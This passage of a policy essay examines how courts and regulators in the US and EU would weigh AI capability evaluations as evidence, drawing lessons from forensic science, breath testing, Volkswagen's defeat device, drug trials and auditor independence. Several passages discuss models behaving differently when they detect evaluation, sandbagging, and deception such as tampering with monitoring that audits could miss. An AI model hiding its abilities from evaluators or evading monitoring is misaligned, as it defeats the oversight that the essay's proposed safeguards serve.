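The remaining two objections are that companies don't need NeurIPS to influence governments, and that strict rules would drive them to publish elsewhere. The reply is that companies submit their work because peer review gives it a legitimacy that their own publications lack. This is true of some research, but a conference can do little about claims that aren't submitted to it. OpenAI published its finding on GPT-5.3-Codex in a system card, and California's SB 53 requires published frameworks and summaries rather than peer-reviewed papers.

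A regulator could refuse to count a test as evidence that a model is below a threshold unless the developer lets at least a vetted outsider examine the test. The developer could still keep the test secret, but would then have to take the precautions that apply above the threshold.

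## What would a court ask of an AI evaluation?

A court may exclude or disbelieve a result even if several laboratories can reproduce it. The judge first decides whether the evidence can be considered at all (its admissibility). The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, then decides how much to believe it (its weight). If whoever is deciding the case remains undecided after hearing both sides, the party with the burden of proof loses.

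If a state's whole case depends on one laboratory's test and the judge excludes that test, the state will probably lose without a trial. If the judge admits it, the developer can still challenge it, but has to persuade the jury.

In most American civil cases, the plaintiff must show that its claim is more likely true than not. California uses this standard, called the preponderance of the evidence, unless another law sets a different one. It is much lower than the 95 per cent confidence that evaluators usually aim for. If a model solves 14 of 50 hacking tasks, and every success rate seemed equally likely before the test, there is about a 93 per cent chance that its true rate is above a threshold of 20 per cent. An evaluator with a 95 per cent rule would call this inconclusive, but a court could find for the state. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), a securities case about reports that a cold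 remedy had caused people to lose their sense of smell, the Supreme Court refused to make statistical significance a requirement.

However, the 93 per cent allows only for chance. The developer would also dispute the tasks, the scaffold and the grading.

### What a regulator can act on

Regulators can often act on weaker evidence than a plaintiff needs. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court let the Environmental Protection Agency cut the lead in petrol even though the evidence of harm was uncertain. The court said that under a precautionary law it would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect".

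The rules of evidence mostly don't bind American agencies. A court reviewing an agency's technical finding usually asks whether the finding was reasonable, rather than deciding the question afresh. *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies on what a law means, but not on scientific facts. If Congress passed a precautionary law, a federal AI regulator could therefore require extra safeguards after an inconclusive test.

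Under SB 53, California's Attorney General must prove in court that a model has crossed a threshold. He can't declare that it has and wait for the company to appeal.

### The federal rules

Federal judges screen expert evidence under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). In that case, the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, whether there are standards for using it, whether the relevant scientists generally accept it, and what its known or potential error rate is. A method doesn't have to satisfy every factor.

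In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the court added that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), which involved an expert on tyre failures, extended the screening to all expert testimony and let judges choose the factors that suit the subject. An AI evaluator therefore can't avoid screening by arguing that evaluation is a craft rather than a science.

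Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert to be qualified and able to help the jury, to have sufficient facts or data, to use reliable methods, and to apply them reliably to the case. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has stated that the party offering the expert must show the judge that these requirements are more likely than not met. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been treating them as questions of weight for the jury. A judge might once have let the jury decide whether a faulty scaffold had spoiled a test, but must now first be satisfied that it probably had not.

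Judges still admit results from software whose reliability is in dispute. Afroze's *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* discusses *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), in which a federal appeals court reversed a decision to exclude results from STRmix, a program that estimates whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixture. The court didn't require separate error rates for simple and complicated mixtures. A developer therefore shouldn't expect a judge to exclude an AI evaluation merely because the laboratory has no separate error rate for each kind of task.

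### Why California is different

A suit under SB 53 would probably go to a California state court, where *Daubert* doesn't apply. Under *People v. Kelly* (1976), a case about voice identification, a party that relies on a new scientific technique must show that scientists generally accept it, that the witness is qualified, and that the witness followed the correct procedures. The court must exclude the evidence if the technique lacks general acceptance, which is only one factor under *Daubert*.

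*Kelly* covers only new scientific techniques, particularly ones that a jury might mistake for certain truth. For other expert opinions, judges rely on *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small dental implant maker had sued the university, and the company's expert estimated its lost profits at up to a billion dollars by comparing it with industry leaders. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the expert's opinion as speculation. Under *Sargon*, a judge can exclude an opinion that has no reasonable basis or doesn't follow from the material the expert relied on, but not just because it is unpersuasive.

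Which test applies could decide a case about AI. If an expert counts the tasks a model solved and the jury can read the transcripts, the evidence looks much like ordinary expert testimony, so *Sargon* probably applies. If the expert used a probe on the model's internal states to show that the model was sandbagging, *Kelly* almost certainly applies. The probe would probably fail that test, because researchers are still finding that such probes detect the wrong thing.

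New York and Illinois, the other states with frontier AI laws, also require general acceptance for new methods, under a test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). Singh and Devi (2026) warn in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* that general acceptance is hard to show for AI, because the technology often changes faster than professional bodies can set standards. But once a California appeals court has approved a technique in a published decision, trial judges can rely on that decision unless scientific opinion changes. The first such ruling on a capability evaluation could therefore influence trial judges for years, even if evaluators have stopped using the version it approved.

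### Would proposed Rule 707 apply?

The federal courts' rules committee has drafted a Rule 707 on AI evidence, but it isn't in force. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. After six months of public comment, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule and redrafted it for further study.

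Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) reports that the committee met again on 15 October. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a letter from the advocacy group LCJ, had described the October symposium as a chance to consider whether the rule was needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

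Rule 707 would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert, when the same conclusion from a person would be expert testimony. It would therefore not apply to a benchmark result that a human expert presents and defends. Furman notes that Rule 702 already applies if an expert relies on AI to reach a conclusion.

A capability evaluation usually tests the model rather than relying on its opinion. An expert has to show that the model found a flaw in a program, but doesn't have to explain how. When an AI grader judges an answer to be correct or dangerous, however, that judgement is a kind of opinion. If a technician with no knowledge of the grader printed out its scores, the draft rule could apply. Rule 702 would require an expert who presented the scores to show that the grader was reliable.

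The notes to the draft direct judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, and whether the opposing side and independent evaluators have access to the system. A judge could ask the same questions about an AI grader under Rule 702 today, so the notes are useful even if the committee abandons the draft.

### Watermarks judged as evidence

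Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, applied the *Daubert* factors to a different technical method, text watermarking. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that software can look for. Tamim and Khan tested three kinds, KGW, Unigram and an open-source version of Google's SynthID, on 30 watermarked texts each. The detectors missed 70, 83 and 80 per cent of the unaltered texts, respectively.

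The researchers then used an AI model to paraphrase the texts. In the texts that a detector had originally caught, paraphrasing removed every KGW and Unigram mark and 98.3 per cent of the SynthID marks. Tamim and Khan conclude that none of the methods satisfies more than two of the five factors.

They also devised a 60-point score for how ready a method is for court. Unigram got exactly the 40 points needed for a conditional pass and cleared all three mandatory checks, although it missed 83 per cent of watermarked texts. One check was repeatability, and repeat runs with the same random seeds gave identical results. This shows that the software is consistent, but a detector could pass this check while missing the same texts every time.

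The study perhaps undervalues positive results. If a prosecutor relies on a detected watermark, the most important figure is how often the detector flags human writing. The KGW detector flagged none of 237 paraphrased human texts, so its true false-positive rate is probably below 1.6 per cent. It flagged 30 per cent of watermarked texts, so a positive result is at least about 19 times as common for watermarked text as for human text. For SynthID, which flagged 20 per cent of watermarked texts and 5.4 per cent of human ones, the ratio is less than 4. A judge could reasonably give weight to a positive result from KGW, but very little to one from SynthID and almost none to a negative result from either.

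Capability evaluations have the same asymmetry, since a model's success is much stronger evidence than its failure. A court should therefore look for the error rate relevant to the claim before it.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer's framework sets its hacking threshold at solving at least 20 per cent of "professional-level network attack tasks". The developer promises to test models with the tools and budget of a well-funded criminal group, and to add safeguards before releasing any model that reaches the threshold. In the developer's own test, with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, a model solves 12 per cent of the tasks. The developer releases the model without the safeguards.

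An outside laboratory tests the same model with its own scaffold and 50 million tokens. The model solves 56 of 200 independent tasks, or 28 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 22.2 to 34.6 per cent. The state sues the company for breaking its framework and calls the laboratory's head of testing as its expert. Assume the state follows *Daubert*, as many do.

**Testing.** The judge would ask whether anyone has tested the method. The laboratory gave the tasks to professional hackers, who solved most of them, and to older models known to be weak, which solved almost none. That is good evidence that the tasks measure hacking skill. Nobody has checked whether the scores predict success against real companies, but the state doesn't need that evidence because the framework defines the threshold by tasks. If the expert also claimed that the model could cause a billion dollars of damage, the judge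 would probably exclude that opinion because of the gap between the data and the conclusion.

**Peer review.** The laboratory has published its method but keeps the tasks secret. That secrecy would normally only reduce the weight of the evidence, especially if outside experts have inspected the tasks in confidence. The developer's experts also need to see the tasks. Afroze describes a split among courts over secret DNA software. A California court refused in 2015 to make a company hand over its source code, while a New Jersey court ordered disclosure in 2021 under a protective order, which limits who may see the material. A similar order would suit secret test tasks. If the laboratory refused to disclose them even under such an order, the judge would have a good reason to exclude the result.

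**Error rate.** The laboratory had decided to report a crossing only if the whole interval was above 20 per cent, which takes at least 52 successes in 200 tasks. A model whose true rate is exactly 20 per cent would get at least that many about 2 per cent of the time. That 2 per cent doesn't account for cheating or grading mistakes, so the laboratory's staff also read all 56 successful transcripts. The finding would still hold if up to 4 of the successes were invalid.

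**Standards.** Evaluators have international guidance but no binding standard, so the laboratory's best answer is that it registered a plan and followed it. If it had instead raised the token limit after a disappointing first run and kept no record of the change, the judge might find that it had not applied its method reliably and exclude the result under the last requirement of Rule 702 or the state's equivalent.

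Whether an evaluation method counts as accepted depends on how the judge describes it. Evaluators widely accept that counting solved tasks measures how well a model does tasks of that kind, but they don't agree on what score shows that a model is dangerous. A careful expert would therefore testify only about how well the model does those tasks.

It would be wrong to demand a perfect result on all five, and a judge would probably admit this evidence.

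### Which model took the test?

The state also has to authenticate the model by showing that the laboratory tested the version the company released. The federal standard is low, because the state needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. For the output of a process or system, Rule 901(b)(9) calls for evidence that the process or system "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a memo to the rules committee that criticised this wording for confusing authentication with reliability. Furman explains that meeting the authentication standard doesn't make AI output reliable enough to admit.

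The easiest case is when the laboratory had the model's weights, because it can calculate their hash and compare it with the one in the company's release records. Under federal Rule 902(14), a qualified person can certify a copy of electronic data in writing, typically by its hash, so the state may not need a witness for this step.

If the laboratory tested the model over the internet, it has only a name, a date and its own transcripts. The state would then need the company's server logs to show which version it tested. If the company had updated the model between its release and the test, the state would have to show that the update didn't matter. And if the company had deleted the original to keep it out of court, the judge could let the jury assume that testing it would have hurt the company's case.

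The transcripts raise another problem, because the expert probably didn't run every test personally. The model's output probably isn't hearsay, because the hearsay rule covers statements by people, but the laboratory staff's notes can be. Under *People v. Sanchez* (2016), an expert in California can't present case-specific facts from such notes as true unless other evidence proves them or an exception applies. The state should therefore be ready to call the people who ran the tests.

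### Cross-examination

The developer's strongest argument is that the laboratory tested something the developer never promised. The developer's framework doesn't mention 50 million tokens, and its own test at 10 million gave 12 per cent. The expert can reply that the developer promised to match the resources of a well-funded criminal group, and that an attempt with 50 million tokens costs about $10. The developer would then have to explain why such a group would stop at 10 million.

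The company's lawyers could also argue that the tasks aren't "professional-level". If the judge agreed, the result would be irrelevant to the threshold. The state would have a much stronger case if some of the tasks came from a benchmark that the company itself had called professional-level in a system card.

They would also ask how many scaffolds the laboratory had tried, and on which tasks. If staff had tuned the scaffold on the 200 scored tasks, the 28 per cent would be too high. The laboratory would have to answer from its records, which should show that staff tuned the scaffold on separate practice tasks and kept the results of every discarded run.

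The hardest question for the expert is whether a third laboratory would also get 28 per cent, and nobody knows the answer. If single results from different laboratories have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, as in the earlier eight-laboratory example, including the uncertainty from using only 200 tasks raises it to about 7.4 points. That leaves roughly an 86 per cent chance that the true rate is above 20 per cent, which is short of 95 per cent but comfortably more likely than not.

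| Weakness | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The laboratory can't show which version it tested | Exclusion |
| The tasks fall outside the framework's definition | Exclusion |
| The laboratory changed its method after seeing results and kept no record | Possible exclusion |
| The developer's experts can't inspect the tasks at all | Possible exclusion |
| The expert predicts a catastrophe from the score | Exclusion of that opinion only |
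| The method has no peer-reviewed publication | Less weight, but a serious problem if *Kelly* applies |
| The developer's own test gave a lower score | Less weight |
| The simulated networks had no defenders | Less weight, unless the threshold requires them |
| The state paid the laboratory | Less weight |

### The developer's own reports

A state may not need an outside laboratory if the company has already described the danger. Courts generally admit a party's own statements when its opponent offers them, despite the usual limits on hearsay. The state could therefore use a company's system card, usually without first having to prove that the company's tests were reliable. The card's wording determines what it proves, and a "cannot rule out" statement like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex mainly shows what the company knew.

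This gives companies a reason to be less candid. They could also run tests through their lawyers and claim the reports are privileged. Privilege protects communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts, so a court could still order them to disclose the scores.

Some companies have asked courts to protect candid self-criticism directly. A California appeals court refused in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996). In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect routine safety reviews, partly because companies have other good reasons to conduct them, such as avoiding accidents and lawsuits.

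That reasoning is fairly convincing about whether companies will test, particularly where the law requires it, but less convincing about what they will write down. If an evaluator writes that "better elicitation might have raised this score", a future plaintiff could quote that against the company, and the company may lose nothing by deleting the sentence.

Lawmakers could bar states from using a company's precautionary classification to prove that a model had crossed a threshold, so that companies aren't afraid to classify models cautiously. Federal and Californian rules already do this for repairs made after an accident, which plaintiffs can't use to prove fault. A state could still use the test scores, and could use the classification to show what the company knew. A broader protection would be a mistake, because companies could hide their most alarming results by labelling them precautionary.

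### Contesting a classification in the EU

The European Union's courts have no equivalent of *Daubert*. They can consider almost any evidence and decide how reliable it is. A developer that disagrees with the Commission's classification of its model can ask the General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

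The leading case on complex findings is *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). The Commission had blocked a maker of drinks cartons from buying a maker of bottling machines, because it predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to dominate the other market. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment of that decision. It accepted that the Commission has some discretion in complex economic matters, but said judges must check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the relevant information, and whether it can support the conclusion.

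Suppose the Commission designates a model because its benchmark scores are close to those of the leading models. The developer could use each part of the test:

- **Accuracy:** The Commission tested a different version of the model, or misreported a score.
- **Reliability:** The model had seen some of the answers in training, or the Commission's own laboratory couldn't repeat the result.
- **Consistency:** Another model with the same scores escaped designation.
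- **Completeness:** The Commission ignored the developer's tests, or compared the model with rivals that were no longer the most advanced.
- **Support for the conclusion:** The scores show that the model is good at exams, not that it has high-impact capabilities.

The last argument is probably the strongest, because few benchmarks resemble the harms the AI Act describes. The Commission could reply that the Act mentions benchmarks, and that it is allowed to act before the science is certain. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's lower court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed despite scientific doubt, but said a purely hypothetical risk wouldn't be enough.

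A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations has a harder case because it must rebut the presumption. If the Commission rejects its arguments, the court will examine whether that rejection was sound, based on the facts at the time of the decision. A better benchmark published a year later won't help the developer in court, but it could support a request for the Commission to reassess a designation, which the Act allows after six months.

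EU judges sometimes find serious faults in technical work. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), about import duty on an electron microscope, the Court of Justice faulted the Commission for relying on a group of experts who lacked the necessary scientific knowledge. More recently, the Commission classified some titanium dioxide powders as suspected causes of cancer when inhaled. The General Court annulled the classification in 2022 because the scientific committee behind it had used an unsuitable figure for the particles' density when assessing a study on rats. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025. A developer could make a similar argument if the AI Office misjudged a benchmark because it overlooked a known fault in the grader.

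## How do other regulated fields make test results reliable?

Forensic science, breath testing, vehicle emissions testing and drug approval have rules about who may run a test, how the laboratory checks its equipment and which records it keeps. These rules apply before anyone disputes a result, in addition to review by a judge, who examines one disputed result at a time, often years after the test. Many of the rules followed a scandal, and AI testing can borrow some of them.

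### Forensic science and the DNA mixtures

In 2015 the FBI reported on 268 trials in which its examiners' testimony about hair comparisons had helped the prosecution. The examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in 257 of them. President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what else could be done about forensic evidence.

PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and measure how often it goes wrong. It has validity as applied if the examiner used it reliably in the particular case. PCAST stressed that neither experience nor professional custom can replace the studies.

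A hacking benchmark could lack either kind of validity. If nobody has shown that models which solve its puzzles can also break into real networks, it lacks foundational validity as a test of that ability, however carefully a laboratory runs it. If the benchmark has foundational validity but the laboratory leaves out a file that the tasks need, the result lacks validity as applied.

According to the National Association of Attorneys General, PCAST found that five forensic methods lacked foundational validity: analysis of bitemarks, firearms, footwear, hair, and complex DNA mixtures. PCAST recommended that federal prosecutors stop offering such evidence and that judges refuse to admit it. The Justice Department declined to follow the recommendation, and courts still admit much of this evidence.

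NIST had already found that laboratories interpret DNA mixtures, which contain DNA from several people, differently. In 2005 it had 69 laboratories interpret the same data, and *Variation in DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Coble, 2015) reports wide variation within and between them. NIST repeated the exercise in 2013 as MIX13, with five invented cases and 108 laboratories. Butler (2018), a NIST scientist, reports that the results varied by more than 20 orders of magnitude, which is the difference between saying that one person in a thousand would fit the evidence and saying that one in 10²³ would.

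In the fifth case, 74 of the 108 laboratories included a person whose DNA wasn't in the mixture. NIST had deliberately made four people's DNA look like a simpler mixture, so this doesn't estimate how often laboratories err in ordinary work. But accreditation alone had not made the laboratories agree. Most American DNA laboratories were already accredited, because federal law requires it of any laboratory that uses the national DNA database.

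Butler's explanation is that the laboratories were working under different rules. He cites a 2014 European exercise in which laboratories produced highly uniform results after structured training on the same software. Many laboratories have since adopted software for mixtures, which they must validate before using it in casework.

NIST could check the laboratories' results because it knew whose DNA was in each mixture. AI evaluations can't be checked this way because nobody knows the true ability of a frontier model.

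### A thermometer in New Jersey

To calibrate a breath-testing machine, a technician heats an alcohol solution to 34°C and feeds the vapour into the machine, which should read a known value. The temperature must be accurate because the vapour contains about 6.5 per cent more alcohol for each extra degree. New Jersey's procedure included checking the temperature with a thermometer traceable to NIST, meaning that a documented chain of comparisons linked the thermometer to the national standard.

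In 2016 prosecutors accused a state police sergeant of skipping that check. The machines he had calibrated had produced 20,667 results in five counties. If one of his solutions had been a degree too cold, its vapour would have contained less alcohol than it should have, and the machine calibrated with it would have read too high. A driver with a true level of 0.075 per cent would have registered 0.080, the legal limit.

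In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the state argued that the breath-testing machines' own temperature probes and other checks were enough to show that the results were reliable. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the state had not proved this by clear and convincing evidence, and ruled the results inadmissible without requiring anyone to show that a particular reading was wrong. The court had accepted this type of machine in 2008 on condition that the state could produce the calibration records, so the state, not the driver, bore the consequences of a gap in those records.

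An automated grader is probably the closest thing to that thermometer in an AI laboratory. If a laboratory grades 20,000 answers with a grader that nobody has checked against human experts, all 20,000 grades are in doubt. But the laboratory can regrade its saved transcripts, whereas nobody can retest a driver's breath from two years ago.

However, NIST keeps no standard unit of hacking ability, so evaluators can't trace a score back to one. An AI grader may also score one model's answers accurately and another's far too generously, whereas a badly calibrated breath machine is wrong in the same direction for every driver.

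### Volkswagen and the road test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American laboratory emissions tests, in which a car runs on rollers. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. One emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times.

Regulators followed up, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected when a car was undergoing the laboratory test. The software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. Volkswagen had put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

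American and European law call this a defeat device, and both define it mainly by its effect. They ban features that make emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet, with a few exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage. Software that detects a test is therefore illegal only if it uses that detection to make the car pollute more at other times. The law bans this because a laboratory test is useful only if it predicts emissions on the road. American law also requires manufacturers to declare and justify any feature that makes the controls less effective, which Volkswagen had not done.

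The EU added road tests for new types of car in 2017. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly because portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones and partly to give manufacturers time to adapt. This allowance acted as a large guard band in the manufacturers' favour.

A similar rule for AI could require developers to declare every filter, routing rule or training method that makes a model behave differently for evaluators than for customers, and ban any that lower the model's measured ability. No frontier AI law appears to contain such a rule. Like the car rules, it would have to apply whether or not the effect was intended, because a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Banning models that recognise tests would probably outlaw most frontier models.

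Models may also behave differently depending on who is asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research in which the nonprofit Transluce kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model was told it was talking to. When told they were talking to employees of AI laboratories, models tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer, though the effects were small on average.

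Devising a road test for a model is much harder. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Steinhardt is probably right about dangerous capabilities, because millions of ordinary conversations might never show whether a model can help make a weapon, whereas any drive shows what a car emits. Sampling is better suited to checking that customers get the same model the evaluators tested.

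### Drug trials and raw data

The United States began requiring drugs to be approved before sale only after a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937 (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress also required proof that a drug works. Since 1962 that proof has had to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The regulations call for a valid comparison with a control group, a method of assigning patients that limits bias, and a written plan for the analysis.

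Some evidence suggests that fixing the plan in advance matters. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. Researchers later had to register that measure in advance, and 2 of the 25 trials published after that found a significant benefit. Other things changed over those years, such as the quality of existing treatments, but registration probably explains part of the fall.

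The rules on raw data came from a different scandal. In the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test, a large American contract laboratory, tested drugs and chemicals on animals for many companies. Government inspectors compared its reports with its records and found invented results. The Food and Drug Administration responded in 1978 with rules on good laboratory practice. A laboratory has to follow a written protocol, have a quality assurance unit whose staff are not working on the study, and keep its raw data so that inspectors can check the final report against them.

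AI evaluators could adopt this fairly easily, because transcripts are raw data and cost little to store. An inspector could pick 50 runs at random and check whether the transcripts support the recorded scores.

The main difference is that a drug company usually wants to find an effect, while an AI developer usually hopes not to. Sloppy trials tend to hide effects, whether the benefit of a drug or the help a model gives in an uplift trial. The drug company therefore has a reason to run a careful trial, while the AI developer can benefit from a sloppy one.

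Drug regulators face the same problem when a company wants to show that its product is no worse than an existing one, since a careless trial can make two different drugs look alike. They ask for evidence that the trial could have detected a difference, which sometimes comes from adding a third group. A biology uplift trial could add a group taught by an experienced scientist. If those volunteers did no better than the people with only the internet, the trial couldn't have detected useful help, and finding no benefit from the model would be very weak evidence that there was none.

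### The machinery these fields share

Laboratories in many fields seek accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration. An accreditation body such as UKAS sends assessors to check that the laboratory is impartial, that its staff are competent, that it has validated its methods and that it knows how uncertain its measurements are. The accreditation covers only particular kinds of test, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water can't claim to be accredited for DNA testing.

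Proficiency tests check whether a laboratory gets the right answer. An organiser, which may be accredited under ISO/IEC 17043, sends samples to laboratories and compares their results. Suppose expert laboratories agree that a reference model solves 40 per cent of a set of tasks, and competent laboratories' results vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. A laboratory that reports 19 per cent is 3.5 standard deviations below the agreed figure ((19 − 40)/6 = −3.5). By the usual convention, a result more than 3 standard deviations away in either direction is a failure, and one between 2 and 3 away is a warning.

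Laboratory staff may take extra care when they know that a sample is a test, which is the human version of evaluation awareness. In a blind test, the organiser disguises the sample as routine work. The Houston Forensic Science Center has run blind tests since 2015. An organiser could test AI evaluators in the same way by commissioning an evaluation of a "new" model that is really the reference model under another name.

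| Element | AI equivalent | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited laboratory (ISO/IEC 17025) | A laboratory whose testing of hacking or biology skills an outside body has assessed | No laboratory appears to be accredited for tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Blind proficiency test (ISO/IEC 17043) | A disguised model with a known score | Not as a regular scheme. The government institutes' joint exercises compared results openly, with no pass mark |
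| Reference material | A frozen model and frozen tasks, with certified scores | Only in part. Models with public weights never change, but nobody certifies their scores |
| Separation of tester from tested | An evaluator that the developer neither chooses nor pays | Only in part, through government institutes and evaluators funded by donors |

A reference model would be the easiest of these to create. A standards body could take a model with public weights, have a dozen laboratories test it, and publish the agreed scores with their uncertainty. The body would need to choose a new model every year or so, because a laboratory that can bring out the full ability of an old model may fail to do so with a much more capable one.

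### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

In most outside evaluations, the developer chooses the evaluator and decides what it may see. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. They compare this with Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to detect fraud. Brundage and colleagues say those auditors earned most of their revenue from a few large clients.

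The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied with the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment. But a regulator could copy the whole arrangement for AI by funding evaluations through a levy on large developers, assigning qualified evaluators by lottery and rechecking some of their results.

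The White House accord lets companies choose their auditors and sets no deadline for finishing the audits, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's safeguards and then audit them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but she is right that the accord leaves these points open.

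Evaluators have proposed rules for themselves. In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum said frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluators working inside them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. It also asked for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. The Forum cited its own standard, AEF-1, as an example of such terms.

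In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that these rules are far too weak and that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. No conflict-of-interest form addresses an evaluator's fear of losing access to the next model after a harsh report. A law that guaranteed access would remove much of that fear, and the European Commission's power to demand a model's weights already does this for the experts it appoints.

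His first article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces how the same donors and staff recur across evaluators and companies. Many of the evaluators grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI. One of his examples is Page Hedley, a former OpenAI adviser who now heads the standards group Guidelight. Such histories show a possible bias but not its direction. Hedley, for example, helped organise a public campaign in 2025 against OpenAI's plan to restructure itself.

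Some of the criticism assumes the opposite bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on evaluators for being too close to effective altruism, whose supporters tend to think AI is very dangerous. Blind proficiency tests would help whether an evaluator is too friendly to companies or too quick to see danger, since they reveal which way a laboratory's results lean.

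### Working inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They could publish their findings, but the company could redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive. Amodei says it could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would still be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The AI Evaluator Forum would set a time limit on redactions and restrict what they may cover. Someone other than the company should probably also settle disputes over redactions, because readers can't judge whether a deleted paragraph was really a trade secret.

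Edwards also calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture", in which evaluators adopt the company's point of view. Chiodo says the same of evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks. But he also says that auditors need access to people more than they need documents, because being given a million documents helps them no more than being given none. Rotating the evaluators would be a reasonable compromise, although each new team would spend its first weeks learning how the company works.

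There may not be enough qualified people to do this work. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. Demand is also rising quickly. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with outside evaluators.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much confidence each audit can support. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the dates are their expectations as of January 2026.

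| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What it could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, staff interviews, records of decisions | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
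| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Wholly new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

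The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels weren't yet feasible, and both dates assumed large investments soon. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. Still, the table shows plainly how little a cheap audit can find.

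For a legal threshold, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor runs its own tests but trusts much of what the company says. An AAL-2 auditor also reruns a sample of the company's internal evaluations and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. A regulator who wants to know whether a developer's score is reproducible therefore needs at least an AAL-2 audit. That audit would cost $1 million, the same as the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53.

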